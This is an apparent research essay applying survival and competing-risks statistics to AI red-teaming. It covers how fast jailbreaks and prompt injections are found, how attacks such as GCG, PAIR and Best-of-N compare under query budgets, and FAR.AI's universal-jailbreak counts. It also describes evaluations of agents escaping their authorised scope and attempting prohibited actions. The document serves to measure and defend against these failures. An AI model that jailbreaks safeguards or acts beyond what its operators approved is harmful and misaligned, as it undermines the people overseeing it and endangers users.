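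A repair creates a new target, and the sessions on it form a new risk set (the group in which the event could still happen). The same applies when a programme moves to a new model. OpenAI announced that it would drop GPT-5.5 from its biology bounty after 27 July 2026, leaving only GPT-5.6. A tester with 100 unsuccessful hours on GPT-5.5 is right-censored at 100 hours on that model and starts at zero on GPT-5.6, although the log should record the earlier experience. Because the date was fixed in advance, this censoring does not depend on how close anyone was to succeeding. If the developer instead replaces a version because persuasion has succeeded, that discovery also ends the search for prompt injection on that version. Treating this as independent censoring requires the same untestable assumption as before.

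Bans are a particular problem on public platforms. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, invites reports of ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans (OpenAI, 2026). If suspicious prompts lead to a ban, the platform may remove testers just as their attacks are about to work. The remaining sessions would then make the model look more robust than it is. If the log records each warning before a ban, the analyst can use the weights described earlier to correct for at least part of this bias.

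Simultaneous events matter most when the causes are failure modes. In an early test of a defence called Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. One such attack produces ten failures, but it would be wrong to analyse them as ten independent discoveries.

Testers can also reach the same overall result through several separate discoveries. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports on a later public challenge with eight levels and 339 participants. Of the four winning teams, one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two used several different jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that answered all ten questions and $10,000 for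 the first team to answer them with several prompts.

The simplest solution is to give joint discoveries their own category, so that the first failure can be A alone, B alone, or both together. If the analyst instead put tied events in a random order, B would appear in the log almost instantly after A, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that finding A makes B much easier to find.

### Prompt injection before and after persuasion

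When testing continues, a multi-state model can describe how the hazard of one attack, such as prompt injection (B), changes after another, such as persuasion (A), succeeds. To study B, we place each session in one of three states: neither found, A found but not B, or B found. The model uses the cause-specific hazards h_A(t) and h_B(t), plus a third hazard, h_B|A(t, a), which is the rate of finding B at time t among sessions that found A at time a and have not yet found B. We can estimate this third hazard only from sessions that continue after A. Medical statisticians call this an illness-death model, because a patient may fall ill before dying or die without the illness. *Penalized Estimation of Frailty-Based Illness-Death Models for Semi-Competing Risks* (2022) defines it by the same three hazards.

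To fit the model, the analyst splits each session at the moment of the first discovery. Suppose the tester in session 2 had continued and found a prompt injection at hour 4. The first two hours would count as time before A, with no discovery of B, and the next two as time after A, ending in a discovery of B. Counting all four hours as time after A would underestimate the rate of B after A, because the tester had not yet found A during the first two.

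If the rates are constant within each state, the estimates are simple. Suppose that testers make 16 discoveries of B in 400 hours before finding A, and 6 in 300 hours after finding it. The rates are 0.04 and 0.02 per hour, so the rate ratio is 0.50. The standard error of its logarithm depends only on the numbers of discoveries:

√(1/16 + 1/6) ≈ 0.479

The 95% interval is therefore

0.50 × exp(±1.96 × 0.479), or 0.20 to 1.28

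The true rate after A could be anywhere from a fifth of the earlier rate to somewhat above it. If the ratio stayed at 0.50, the interval would need about 1,300 hours of testing, instead of the 700 here, to just exclude 1.

More hours would not remove the confounding caused by skill. Skilled testers find A early, so they spend more of their time in the "after" state, while novices spend most of theirs in the "before" state. The same 22 discoveries could break down like this:

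| Testers | B before A | B after A | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 in 100 hours | 5 in 200 hours | 0.36 |
| Novices | 9 in 300 hours | 1 in 100 hours | 0.33 |
| All | 16 in 400 hours | 6 in 300 hours | 0.50 |

The rate falls by about two-thirds after A in both groups, but by only half in the combined data. Experts are more skilled, and they contribute a quarter of the hours before A but two-thirds of the hours after it, so the combined data understate the fall. If the fall within each group were smaller, the combined ratio of the rate after A to the rate before it could be above 1.

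An analyst who knows the testers' experience can compare rates among testers with similar experience. But skill is hard to measure, and *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (2022) warns that in most applications it is unrealistic to assume that the measured covariates fully explain the link between the two event times. It therefore gives each subject a frailty that affects all three hazards.

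Whether to remove the effect of tester skill depends on the question. The ratios within each group are better for asking whether finding A makes B harder to find. The combined ratio is right for asking when B would have turned up in the sessions that A would normally have ended, because the answer depends on the mix of testers. This ratio is an average version of the one for which Slud and Rubinstein had to assume a value, because their data stopped at the first event. Researchers can estimate it when testing continues.

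The analyst can answer the second question without a statistical model, by ignoring A and drawing an ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve for the time to B, as Hazimeh and colleagues did for each bug. That curve gives the probability of finding B by a given time when testers continue after finding A. It may not hold once the developer has retrained the AI to resist persuasion.

### Which clock to use

The analyst also has to decide how h_B|A depends on time. Under the Markov assumption, it depends on the time since the session began but not on when the tester found A. A semi-Markov model instead measures time from the discovery of A. If testers try their best prompt injections first and gradually run out of ideas, time since the session began is more suitable. If a persuasion success reveals something about the model that helps the tester for the next half hour, time since A is better.

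The same choice arises when one type of event can happen repeatedly. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial in which 1,022 heart failure patients had 3,016 further hospital stays and 663 died. An analysis of first events could use at most one event per patient, or 28% of the total.

The Andersen–Gill and Prentice–Williams–Peterson models both extend the Cox model to repeated events, such as hospital stays. The Andersen–Gill model uses one baseline hazard for all of a patient's stays, while the Prentice–Williams–Peterson model gives the first, second and later stays separate baselines. *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints* explains that the second model can measure time either from the start of observation or from the previous event. For red-teaming, separate baselines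 are more realistic because a tester's second prompt injection may come much faster than the first. But only testers who have already succeeded twice can contribute to the baseline for a third discovery, and those testers are unlikely to be typical.

Schmeller and colleagues advise caution when adjusting an Andersen–Gill model for the number of earlier discoveries, because the treatment may have affected that number. A defence that prevents first discoveries also leaves testers with fewer earlier successes to build on, and the adjustment would remove this part of its benefit from the estimate.

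They prefer summaries such as the average number of events by a given time, which do not need the Markov assumption. But these summaries require random censoring, which is stricter than independent censoring because the end of observation must be unrelated to the events. A red team that stops all its sessions after the fifth failure can still estimate cause-specific hazards, but it can't rely on this result to justify its estimate of the average number of discoveries. A fixed budget of hours would satisfy the stricter condition.

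### Duplicates and late reports

A second successful prompt may exploit the same weakness as the first, whereas a second hospital stay is clearly a new event. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out that many inputs can trigger one bug, so a fuzzer that causes more crashes than another may have found fewer bugs. Duplicates can also hide real discoveries. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes thousands of crashes from a single bug in tests of firmware, the software built into devices. The researchers found an additional bug among one fuzzer's crashes that evaluations of five other fuzzers had overlooked, probably because there were so many crashes.

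Red teams should merge duplicate reports of a failure within a session but keep those that come from different testers. If 20 people each find a weakness at a rate of 0.01 per hour, each needs 100 hours on average, but the first to find it will take an average of five hours. A bounty programme that keeps only the first report records the five hours. Someone who reads that figure as the time one attacker would need will underestimate the attacker's time by a factor of 20. Magma avoids the problem because its ten campaigns give ten separate times for each bug.

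Bounty records also tend to show when somebody reported a failure, which may be well after they found it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time, so a tester who succeeds once has to repeat the attack before reporting it. An attack that works one time in ten never qualifies. Anthropic's security bounty similarly requires detailed, reproducible steps.

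Reporting delays can reverse the order of discoveries. Suppose a tester finds a persuasion attack at hour 2 and reports it at hour 6, but finds a prompt injection at hour 3 and reports it at hour 4. The prompt injection comes first in a log of reports. If the developer changes the model at hour 5, the persuasion attack will also appear to belong to the wrong version. Ding and Le Goues used the time of the report as the time of detection, which is reasonable for an automated service that files its own reports but riskier when people file them.

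Sometimes the analyst knows only that a failure happened between two checks, for example because a judge reviews the transcripts every two hours. If the session ends before the next check, an undetected failure may already have occurred. *Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes* describes the same problem in patients who die between kidney tests. Censoring them at death assumes that the disease had not progressed since the last test. In a simulation, censoring at death and censoring at the last test both gave biased estimates for factors that also affect the risk of death. An illness-death model can allow for progression between the last test and death, but a red team that keeps timestamped transcripts can find the actual time of the failure.

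Publication rules also leave some recent reports out of the data. Google's service releases a bug report 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first. When Ding and Le Goues collected their data in 2020, some reports from the previous few months were still private. The recent reports they could see were therefore more likely to describe bugs that developers had fixed quickly.

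## How effort and differences between targets shape the hazard

All four approaches estimate how quickly failures appear, but none shows whether that speed reflects the model or the people attacking it. A low hazard for prompt injection may mean only that the testers seldom tried it or weren't good at it. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model and analysed red-teaming in terms of the capability gap between them. They warn that ordinary prompt-writing attacks may stop working once targets become more capable than their attackers. If so, the hazard depends on both attacker and target, and a new attacker can change it as much as a new target can.

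### Choosing a clock

The unit of time already builds in assumptions about the attacker. Each common choice suits a different question:

| Clock | Question it suits | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | When will the developer next need to issue a repair? | How many people are attacking |
| Tester hours | How much skilled labour does a failure cost? | The testers' skill and tools |
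| Queries to the model | How many chances does a monitor have to catch the attacker? | How much work the attacker does between queries |
| Turns in one conversation | Does pressure build up as a conversation goes on? | What the earlier turns contained |
| Computation | What does an automated attack cost to run? | The size of the attacking and target models |

To convert between clocks, multiply by the pace of the attack:

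hazard per hour = queries per hour × hazard per query

Suppose a program sends 1,000 disguised requests an hour, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a person sends ten persuasive messages an hour, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Both attacks have a hazard of about 0.1 per hour, but the hazard per query is a hundred times higher for persuasion. The choice between measuring time in hours or in queries can't change which failure came first within a single session, but it affects comparisons between sessions or between attacks that ran separately.

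He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue for measuring effort by the number of queries to the target. Every attacker without access to a model's internals has to send queries, and anyone can count them. Queries are also scarce, because companies limit how many a user can send and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to count the arithmetic operations that the attacking, target and judging models perform, because two attacks can use the same number of steps but very different amounts of computation. Against an early version of Tulu 3 that had no safety training, GCG and an attack that applies ready-made templates both succeeded on every request within ten steps. But GCG, which tests 128 variants of a prompt at every step, needed 6.4 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate.

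Queries to the target and calls to the attacking model need to be counted separately. He and colleagues found that the attack ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of requests across five models, with an average of 3.9 queries to the target. But ReNeLLM may rewrite a prompt many times with its own attacking model before sending it. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt until one version works, used 42.5 queries on average and no attacking model. He and colleagues therefore report both counts, so they don't have to decide how many queries to the target are equivalent to one call to the attacking model.

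### Rankings that depend on the budget

When the success curves of two attacks cross, their ranking depends on the number of queries. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that TAP, which uses a second model to refine its prompts, had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five queries, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 queries, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the attack and its computing budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Under PAIR, another attack that uses a second model to rewrite prompts, the original was more robust at small budgets and less robust at large ones. Under GCG, the safety-trained version was less robust at every budget, and the attack succeeded on 67% of requests within ten steps, compared with 36% for the original.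 The researchers suggest that GCG did better against the safety-trained version because the safety training used prompts in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings of characters unlike anything in that training. A Cox model with a single hazard ratio for the safety training would hide both the change with budget under PAIR and the difference between the two attacks.

The benchmark *MT-JailBench* compares five multi-turn attacks under generous and tight budgets. On GPT-5, the tight budget cut Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9%, but Foot-In-The-Door's only from 71.1% to 65.4%, so the two swapped first and second place. The judge mattered even more, since Foot-In-The-Door's rate under the tight budget was only 7.6%, the lowest of the five, when three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded.

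The tight budget in *MT-JailBench* allows at most ten interactions, compared with 50 under the generous one, and it also limits retries and forbids the attacker to start over. One attack, Crescendo, did slightly better against GPT-4o under the tight budget (79.3%) than under the generous one (74.2%). Except by chance, this couldn't happen if the tight budget only stopped the attack earlier. The two figures therefore aren't points on one survival curve, and an analyst can't combine them into a hazard.

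A ranking can also depend on when the analyst stops the clock. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* proposes a score that discounts slow successes. A success that takes K queries after the first, out of a maximum of N, counts as

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

so an immediate success counts as 1 and one that uses the whole budget counts as 0.8. On the model Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and a method that rewrites each request only once succeeded on 25%. After the discount, PAIR scored 24.8% and fell just behind. But PAIR's score dropped by exactly a fifth on all three models in the study, as though every success had used the full budget. The paper defines an attack as ending at its first success, yet it also reports that PAIR ran through all 20 of its iterations. If the successes on Mistral had come even slightly before the end, and the log had recorded when, PAIR would have kept its lead.

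### Effort share and yield

Choosing tester hours as the clock still leaves open how the testers spent those hours. The hazard of attack type k is the product of two quantities:

h_k(t) = e_k(t) × y_k(t)

Here e_k is the effort share, the fraction of the session's time that testers spend on that attack type. The yield y_k is the number of discoveries per hour actually spent on it. The constant hazards in the earlier ten-hour example could have arisen like this:

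| Attack type | Effort share | Yield per hour | Hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Disguised text | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Prompt injection | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

An hour of work on disguised text is as likely to uncover a failure as an hour on prompt injection. The hazard for disguised text is four times as high only because testers spend four times as long on it, so a developer who ranked the two weaknesses by hazard would be ranking them by how much time testers spend on each.

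This also changes the forecast for a repair. The earlier figure of 31.5% for disguised text assumed, in effect, that testers would go on spending half their time on an attack that no longer worked. If they share that time between the other two attacks in proportion to their current effort, disguised text gets 80% of the session and prompt injection 20%. The hazards become 0.08 and 0.02, and the incidence of disguised text is

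(0.08/0.10) × (1 − exp(−0.10 × 10)) = 50.6%

The next table compares three ways of spending the time after the repair:

| Testers' response | Disguised text | Prompt injection | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying persuasion | 31.5% | 7.9% | 39.3% |
| Share the time in proportion | 50.6% | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| Move all of it to prompt injection | 25.3% | 37.9% | 63.2% |

Before the repair, the chance of any failure was 77.7%. The repair appears to halve it if testers don't adapt, but reduces it by less than a fifth if they do. The last two rows have the same total because the two remaining attacks have equal yields, so the testers' choice between them affects only which type of failure they find. Before the repair, a determined attacker who knew the yields would have used only persuasion and succeeded within ten hours 86.5% of the time.

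The estimated yield of an attack type is the number of discoveries divided by the hours spent on that type, not by all the hours in the session. In the earlier log of ten sessions, testers worked for 31 hours and found three first failures through persuasion, two through disguised text and one through prompt injection. If they divided their time as in the table above, the estimated yields are 3/15.5, 2/12.4 and 1/3.1, or 0.19, 0.16 and 0.32 per hour. Prompt injection had the lowest hazard of the three but the highest estimated yield. That estimate comes from one discovery in about three hours, and its exact 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.8 per hour. If testers never try an attack type, its estimated hazard is zero, but its yield is unknown.

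Most logs don't record effort at this level of detail. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in research on AI agents. It notes that two studies of agents' behaviour estimated hazards at each step but didn't treat the budget as exposure (the number of opportunities for an event to happen). It concludes that the statistical methods are ready and that the obstacle is that evaluations seldom record the outcome of each attempt.

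Yield depends less on the testers than hazard does, but it still depends on them. They may try prompt injection only when they notice an opening, which makes their few hours on it unusually productive. Extra hours moved to prompt injection after another attack is repaired would then produce less. If the half of the session freed by the repair is only half as productive as the time already spent on the two remaining attacks, the total hazard after the repair is 0.075 instead of 0.10, and the chance of any failure within ten hours is 52.8%.

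Some attacks also run out of new prompts to try. CodeAttack, which hides requests in computer code, has eight fixed templates. He et al. sent each template once, with the randomness in the model's replies turned off. On average, the eight templates together succeeded on 90.7% of requests, but the attack yields nothing after the eighth query, however much time the attacker has left.

### Attacks invented partway through

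Testers can't try an attack that nobody has thought of. Suppose a team logs 800 hours on a model version before it learns of a new attack and 200 hours afterwards, and five sessions end in a failure from that attack. Dividing the five failures by all 1,000 hours gives a hazard of 0.005 per hour. But only the last 200 hours could have produced such a failure, so the hazard is 0.025 per hour. A developer who wants to predict failures now that everyone has heard of the attack needs the higher figure.

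A session joins the denominator for an attack type only when that attack becomes available to the tester, which statisticians call delayed entry. If the attack becomes available at hour 6, the session joins at hour 6, not hour 0. The target has already withstood six hours of other attacks by then, so the analyst should compare the session with others that have lasted as long.

The team also needs to record when somebody first tried the attack, because testers tend to remember a new method from the day it worked. If they date the attack from its first success, the log leaves out the unsuccessful hours before it, and the estimated hazard will be too high.

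### Falling hazards without any change in the targets

A hazard can fall during a session because effort drops, for example if testers give up on persuasion after the first hour. But a pooled hazard can also fall when effort, skill and each target stay the same throughout.

Suppose an automated attacker works on 1,000 forbidden requests. Each try has a 0.5 chance of success on half of them and a 0.01 chance on the other half. On the first try, 250 easy requests and 5 hard ones fail, so the hazard is 0.255. That leaves 250 easy requests and 495 hard ones, and the hazard on the second try is

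(250 × 0.5 + 495 × 0.01) / 745 = 0.174

By the fifth try, only about 31 easy requests remain among 512, and the hazard is 0.040. The model hasn't become more resistant to any request. In general, if p is the chance of success per try and varies between targets, the pooled hazard at try t is

h(t) = E[p(1 − p)^(t−1)] / E[(1 − p)^(t−1)]

The hazard is the average of p among the targets that haven't failed yet. It can only decrease or stay level, because the targets with the highest p tend to fail first.

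Differences of this kind probably explain the falling hazard that Topol found when repeating prompts to Phi-3 Mini. This explanation requires that the model started each try afresh, which Topol implies but doesn't quite state. If the model did start afresh, the chance of success on a given prompt never changed, so apart from random variation, only differences between prompts could make the pooled hazard fall.

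In the published figures, 57% of prompts survived five tries and 48% survived ten. If all prompts had been equally difficult, only about 32% would have survived ten, since 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32. Part of the difference comes from the three categories of harm, whose ten-try survival ranged from 20% for misinformation to 75% for illegal activities. Assuming a constant hazard within each category raises the predicted survival to about 38%. The rest must come from differences between prompts in the same category, or from chance, since each category had only 20 prompts.

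Topol instead interprets the early peak as a period when the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests resetting the conversation during it. If every attempt already starts a new conversation, a reset would change nothing. A rapidly falling hazard means that the easiest prompts work almost immediately, so it would not make a model suitable for brief interactions, contrary to Topol's proposal.

The target can change within one conversation because the model's earlier replies affect its later ones. Li and colleagues, who count turns in a single conversation, found that an abrupt change of subject sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, while drift accumulated over the conversation lowered it. They call the second result counterintuitive, but selection might contribute to it, since conversations that have drifted far without a wrong answer may involve easier questions.

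### Predicting success at larger budgets

If differences between targets follow a known pattern, an analyst can use them to predict what a much larger budget would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that each request has a fixed chance of success per try and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The pooled hazard at try t is then

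h(t) = α / (α + β + t − 1)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the hazard falls from 9.1% on the first try to 0.4% on the hundredth. For large N, the share of requests that withstand N tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). An analyst who knows the share that withstood n tries can therefore predict the share for a larger number:

S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 20% of requests withstand 100 tries and α is 0.4. The formula predicts that 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 8%, will withstand 1,000 tries, for a success rate of 92%. A model that assumes all requests are equally difficult would predict almost 100%. The baseline that Feng and colleagues compare with SABER underestimates the rate instead. It treats each request's observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that a request that withstood 100 tries will withstand any number, and its prediction can't exceed 80%.

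Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the baseline. One attack made random changes to the text of requests. Against GPT-4.1 mini, its actual success rate was 92.6% according to one judge, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the baseline 77.2%. The same attack was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues caution that α and β are specific to the set of requests, attacker, model and judge, and may change if the requests do.

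SABER is less reliable at larger numbers of tries. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 requests and found that the share of requests still unbroken doesn't follow a fixed power of N. SABER's predictions of that share, again based on 100 tries, were typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another. Biroli's proposed alternative, which assumes a different distribution of difficulty across requests, was off by a factor of about 1.2. On the first model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. They diverged only when fewer than one request in 1,000 should have remained unbroken, so the practical difference on that model is tiny.

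Biroli also shows how a small test set can distort the end of the curve. Once only the hardest request is left, the targets are no longer mixed, so the pooled hazard stops falling and becomes constant. Other researchers had reported a similar change at large budgets. In Biroli's data, the change came later when the set of requests was larger, which suggests that it reflects the size of the test set rather than the model's behaviour.

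In a human check, only 14% of the replies that the main automated judge had flagged on one model were harmful. When Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels, the estimated difficulty of the requests rose, but the new model still predicted better than SABER.

### Repeating the same task

An analyst who sees a falling hazard and doesn't know how the targets differ can test for differences by attacking each target again from the beginning. In the example with 1,000 requests, 25.5% fail on the first try. If all requests were equally difficult, 25.5% of the requests that failed would also fail on the first try of a second run. With the actual mixture, 49% would, because nearly all the requests that failed on the first try are easy.

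Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, develops this idea for a different kind of failure. Researchers often plot an AI agent's chance of completing a task against the time a person would need for it. Several had concluded from the shape of these curves that an agent's hazard of failure declines during a task. Zhao proves that the curves can't establish this. In one example, falling, constant and rising hazards within each task all produce exactly the same curve, given suitable differences in difficulty between tasks.

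Repeated runs can distinguish these possibilities. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In Zhao's examples, two successes at the one-hour task are as hard as one success at a task of about 1.4 hours if the hazard rises, or about 2.4 hours if it falls. The runs must be independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. An automated attacker can meet this condition if it keeps no record of earlier runs, unlike a person who remembers what worked last time.

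Zhao's method also relies on a "prefix assumption" that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which a 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step one. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B completed the first 24 steps correctly in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The assumption failed in all four experiments, which covered two models. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

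The same problem could arise in red-teaming. A tester with ten hours may spend the first two studying the model, while a tester with two hours starts attacking at once. Sessions with different budgets would then have different hazards even in the hours they share, and an analyst who combined them would mistake a difference in planning for a change in the model. A red-team log with timestamps can reveal this violation of the prefix assumption, because it shows how many sessions with each budget had found a failure by hour 2. Data on completed tasks usually lack this information because they record only whether each task succeeded.

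## What published red-teaming records can estimate

Most published tests of AI agents also leave out the timing of events. Mohamed Aly Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audits 102 of them using a competing-risks model that a red team could adapt with few changes.

### Completion, safe stopping and escape

In the model, an agent attempts a task up to K times. A run can end in three main ways. The agent can complete the task as authorised, or it can stop safely by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a human. It can also escape its scope, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside what the operator approved. A run that is still going after K attempts is right-censored.

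Let s, g and e be the hazards of completion, safe stopping and escape at each attempt, and let h be their sum. The probability of escape within K attempts is a cumulative incidence:

F_E(K) = ∑ e_t × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − h_(t−1)), summed over attempts t = 1 to K

If the hazards are constant, this becomes

F_E(K) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

Bouke gives an example in which the agent never stops safely, and completion and escape are equally likely at every attempt. If both hazards are 0.01, the probability of escape within ten attempts is 9.1% (the paper prints 9.2%). If both are 0.10, the probability is 44.6%. Either agent would have a 50% chance of escaping with an unlimited budget, so the ratio of the two hazards alone doesn't determine the risk at a limited budget.

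The formula can also be solved for the largest acceptable number of attempts. An operator who will tolerate a 5% chance of escape can give the slower agent five attempts but can't give the faster agent any, because its first attempt carries a 10% risk.

Bouke splits the escape hazard into the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and the probability that the attempt takes effect, much as the previous section split a hazard into effort share and yield. Bouke cites an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. Those figures separate the agent's behaviour from the protection its environment provided, but we can't recover a hazard per attempt from them because they are incidences over whole runs.

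A red team would replace the three endings with attack types. It would also have to record how testers divide their time, which Bouke's model doesn't need because no attacker is choosing what to try next.

### What 102 evaluations recorded

The audit covers evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Only 26 released step-level data, 20 in full and six in part. For the others, the published escape rate is at best an incidence at the budget the designers chose.

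A more basic problem is that 79 of the 102 don't separate an exhausted budget from a failure at the task. Suppose 100 agents start a task, 40 are recorded as failures, and six escape on the second attempt. If the 40 gave up on the first attempt, 60 agents were still running at the second, and the hazard of escape was 6/60, or 10%. If the 40 kept trying until their budget ran out, the hazard was 6/100, or 6%. The published totals would be the same in both cases.

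Bouke also found that evaluations measured attempts in 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, and that 90 evaluations didn't state whether the agent knew its budget. An agent that knows it has two attempts left may behave differently from one that doesn't, so hazards measured under one budget may not apply under another.

No evaluation recorded everything the hazard model requires. The closest was a study of reasoning effort that released 840 runs with enforced budgets of 20 and 32 turns. It recorded blocked attempts separately from successful ones and exhausted budgets separately from failures, but it had no category for safe stopping.

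Even when outcomes include a category for safe stopping, they may not include an agent's failed attempts to stop. Bouke also reviewed 22 incident reports. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the run continued because the abort command was misconfigured. If only outcomes were logged, that agent's estimated hazard of safe stopping would be zero.

The audit has one author, and some of its answers depend on judgement. A second coder checked 30 of the evaluations and agreed with 50% to 80% of the original answers, depending on the question. Agreement was lowest on what counted as an attempt and whether the step-level data had been released. Bouke then tightened the rules, and a third pass covered 50 evaluations, including all 26 with step-level data. Even if every doubtful answer is read as generously as possible, none of the 26 meets all the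 conditions, so the main conclusion is more reliable than the individual counts.

The figure of 79 needs more care because Bouke coded silence as a "no", and some of those research teams may have the distinction in their unpublished logs. The audit also excludes single-turn jailbreak benchmarks, so its counts shouldn't be generalized to all jailbreak testing.

### Expert hours

AISI publishes something closer to a time to first failure. It compared two systems released six months apart and reported 10 minutes of expert work for one and more than 7 hours for the other, a difference of about 40-fold. Each figure is a single first-failure time for one failure mode (help with biological misuse), with no breakdown by attack type.

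Two timings can differ widely by chance. If both searches have the same constant hazard, the probability that one takes at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r). For r = 40 this is 4.9%, so a 40-fold gap is barely large enough to reject equal robustness at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the true ratio of average times runs from about 1 to about 1,560. AISI also presents the pair as an example of progress, and pairs chosen for that purpose tend to show larger gaps than random pairs.

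The kind of attack each system required is better evidence of progress than the timings, since only the newer system required a novel attack. This also means the two times measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes include finding and applying an existing attack, but not the time its inventor spent developing it.

Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes the time taken to attack a model as a "pretty rough metric". He reports that, even among recent models, some providers' models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. By the same formula, two equally robust models would produce a tenfold gap 18% of the time. AISI also reports 20 minutes for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one.

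The comparison between request categories is the only one of these that separates failures by cause. On the same model, experts took five hours to find a failure involving biological misuse and 10 minutes to find one involving other harmful requests. If they searched for each kind separately, finding one did not end the search for the other, so the two kinds of failure are not competing risks. In that case, each time directly measures how long that kind of failure takes to find, though there is only one observation of each.

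The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a newer timing. In the spring of 2026, Davies's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. This can't extend the earlier comparison, because the safeguards for hacking and biology may be quite different. It is also unclear whether six hours is working time or elapsed time. In a separate test, four experts worked together on an AI system whose name the newspaper withheld. If a team of that size worked for six hours, the total would be 24 hours of expert labour.

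### Counting jailbreaks in a fixed pool

Timm and colleagues produced a much larger record for FAR.AI in June and July 2026, partly because they didn't stop at the first success. They tested the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on every model. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random from a library of known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

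| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Because the pool of candidates is fixed, an analyst can convert these counts into a hazard per candidate. An attacker who tried the random candidates in a random order would have a 6.3% chance of success with each one against Grok and a 1.8% chance against Gemini. The first success would take about 16 candidates on average for Grok and 53 for Gemini. For the two models with no successes in 1,000 candidates, the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3% per candidate.

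With the expert's candidates, the hazard was 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini. The targets were the same, so the entire difference comes from the expert's choice of what to try. This is the clearest evidence in these records that a hazard depends on the attacker as well as the model.

The costs that FAR.AI published need to be read carefully, because they measure two different things. The $58 for Grok is an average, in which the total spending is divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For the cost of finding the first one, Timm and colleagues have a separate estimate for each domain:

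cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success

For Grok, this cost ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyber. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for cyber, which is probably an average per jailbreak again. It also states that $58 was enough to obtain harmful information in every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

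The estimate of the first cost assumes a constant hazard per candidate, then adds a correction for near-duplicates on the grounds that ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated jailbreaks. That reasoning is doubtful for the attacker the researchers describe, who draws candidates from the pool at random. If ten of the 1,000 candidates work, that attacker will need about 91 draws on average to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which may not contain that idea.

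Sorting the successes by domain would give an analysis by failure mode, but many jailbreaks were universal in several domains. These are simultaneous events, so adding up the counts by domain would count those jailbreaks more than once.

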